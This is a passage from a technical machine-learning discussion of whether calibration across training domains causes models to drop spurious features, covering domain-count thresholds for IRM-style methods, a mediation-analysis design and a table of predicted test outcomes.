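| 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The usable spurious signal falls from the start, but with five domains it is still four times the stable signal, so the most accurate calibrated classifier relies mainly on spurious features. With six domains, the classifier can't use them at all. Its dependence on spurious features falls sharply because the spurious signal is so much stronger than the stable one. If the spurious signal were weak, the constraint would produce a more gradual decline, and the two explanations would be harder to tell apart.

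Aubin and colleagues trained models on two to ten domains using several methods, none of which included a calibration penalty. They tested the models with the spurious features shuffled across examples, which also satisfies the condition for splitting the error exactly. With three domains, IRMv1 had an error of about 49%, which is no better than guessing. It approached the best possible result at around six domains. In similar experiments, *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) found that IRMv1 needed more than six domains, while one of the paper's own methods succeeded once there were more than five. Another needed only two domains when the noise of the spurious features differed between them.

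Wald and colleagues note in their supplement that when the noise level varies between domains but not between spurious features, $d+2$ domains are enough for calibration, one more than IRM needs. With five spurious features, calibration has enough with seven domains and IRM with six, so a threshold near six would not be specific to calibration. The experimenter should also vary the number of spurious features, since a real threshold would change with it.

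An experiment that varies the number of domains should keep the total number of examples fixed, because more domains usually mean more data. In the Gaussian model of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, the total number of examples required is roughly constant, since the number required per domain is inversely proportional to the number of domains. The differences between domains must also stay comparable, because in that paper's simulations, making the domains more diverse raised the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

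A gradual decline on real images would be weak evidence against the constraint. The same paper found that as the sample grew, efficient methods switched abruptly from failing to succeeding on simulated data but improved smoothly on Colored MNIST. It also argues that efficient algorithms may fail to find the stable features even when the data are sufficient to identify them. An abrupt fall at the predicted number of domains would be much more informative.

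### What mediation analysis would add

Suppose test 4 shows that the per-domain penalty raises OOD accuracy. Mediation analysis estimates how much of that gain comes through lower spurious dependence. Let $T$ be 1 for networks trained with the penalty and 0 for the rest, let $M(t)$ be the spurious dependence that results from training with $T=t$, and let $R(t,m)$ be the OOD accuracy a network would have if $T=t$ and its dependence were set to $m$. The total effect is

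$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(1,M(1))-R(1,M(0))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(1,M(0))-R(0,M(0))\bigr].$$

The first term is the gain from lower dependence. The second term contains everything else, including a better threshold. For example, suppose the penalty raises accuracy by 12 points and lowers the flip rate from 60% to 20%. If every 10-point fall in the flip rate adds 2 points of accuracy, lower dependence accounts for 8 of the 12 points.

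Randomly assigning the penalty ensures that the two sets of networks don't differ in other ways before training. But the experimenter only observes spurious dependence, so the analysis has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both dependence and accuracy among networks trained with the same loss. It also has to assume that the penalty doesn't change some third quantity that affects both.

Overfitting probably violates the last assumption. The penalty may reduce overfitting, and a network that overfits less may both rely less on colour and read unfamiliar digits better. Adjusting for overfitting doesn't solve this in general, because reducing overfitting would be one of the ways the penalty improves accuracy. It would be better to vary spurious dependence experimentally. On Colored MNIST, one could randomly recolour 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training images and compare how accuracy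 changes with dependence, with and without the penalty. This still assumes that recolouring affects accuracy only through dependence on colour, which is more plausible for digits than for hospital images.

The final calibration error would be a bad mediator because post-hoc recalibration can change it without changing any feature. On the causal view, models generalise better because the requirement to be calibrated across domains shaped their features during training.

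### Predictions of each view

The table gives the predictions for each view taken alone. More than one could be right, and the answer could differ between datasets.

| Test | Calibration removes spurious dependence | Calibration only measures invariance | Both follow from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recalibrate a finished model in each domain | Response to edits stays, because the features are fixed | Response to edits stays | Response to edits stays |
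| 2. Distort the confidences of an invariant model | OOD accuracy stays; in the training version, CLOvE may beat a penalty that only compares domains | OOD accuracy stays; the two penalties tie at equal invariance | OOD accuracy stays; neither penalty beats a domain-blind one that reduces overfitting equally |
| 3. Shuffle the domain labels | The gain disappears | The gain disappears | Most of the gain survives |
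| 4. Same head and data, different losses | Per-domain calibration lowers dependence; pooled calibration does not | Per-domain calibration lowers dependence, but no more than another penalty that achieves equal invariance | Pooled calibration or extra data alone does as well |
| 5. Vary the number of domains | Dependence drops to near zero at the threshold for calibration | Dependence drops wherever the training method achieves invariance, and calibration error follows | Dependence declines gradually, if at all, with no threshold |
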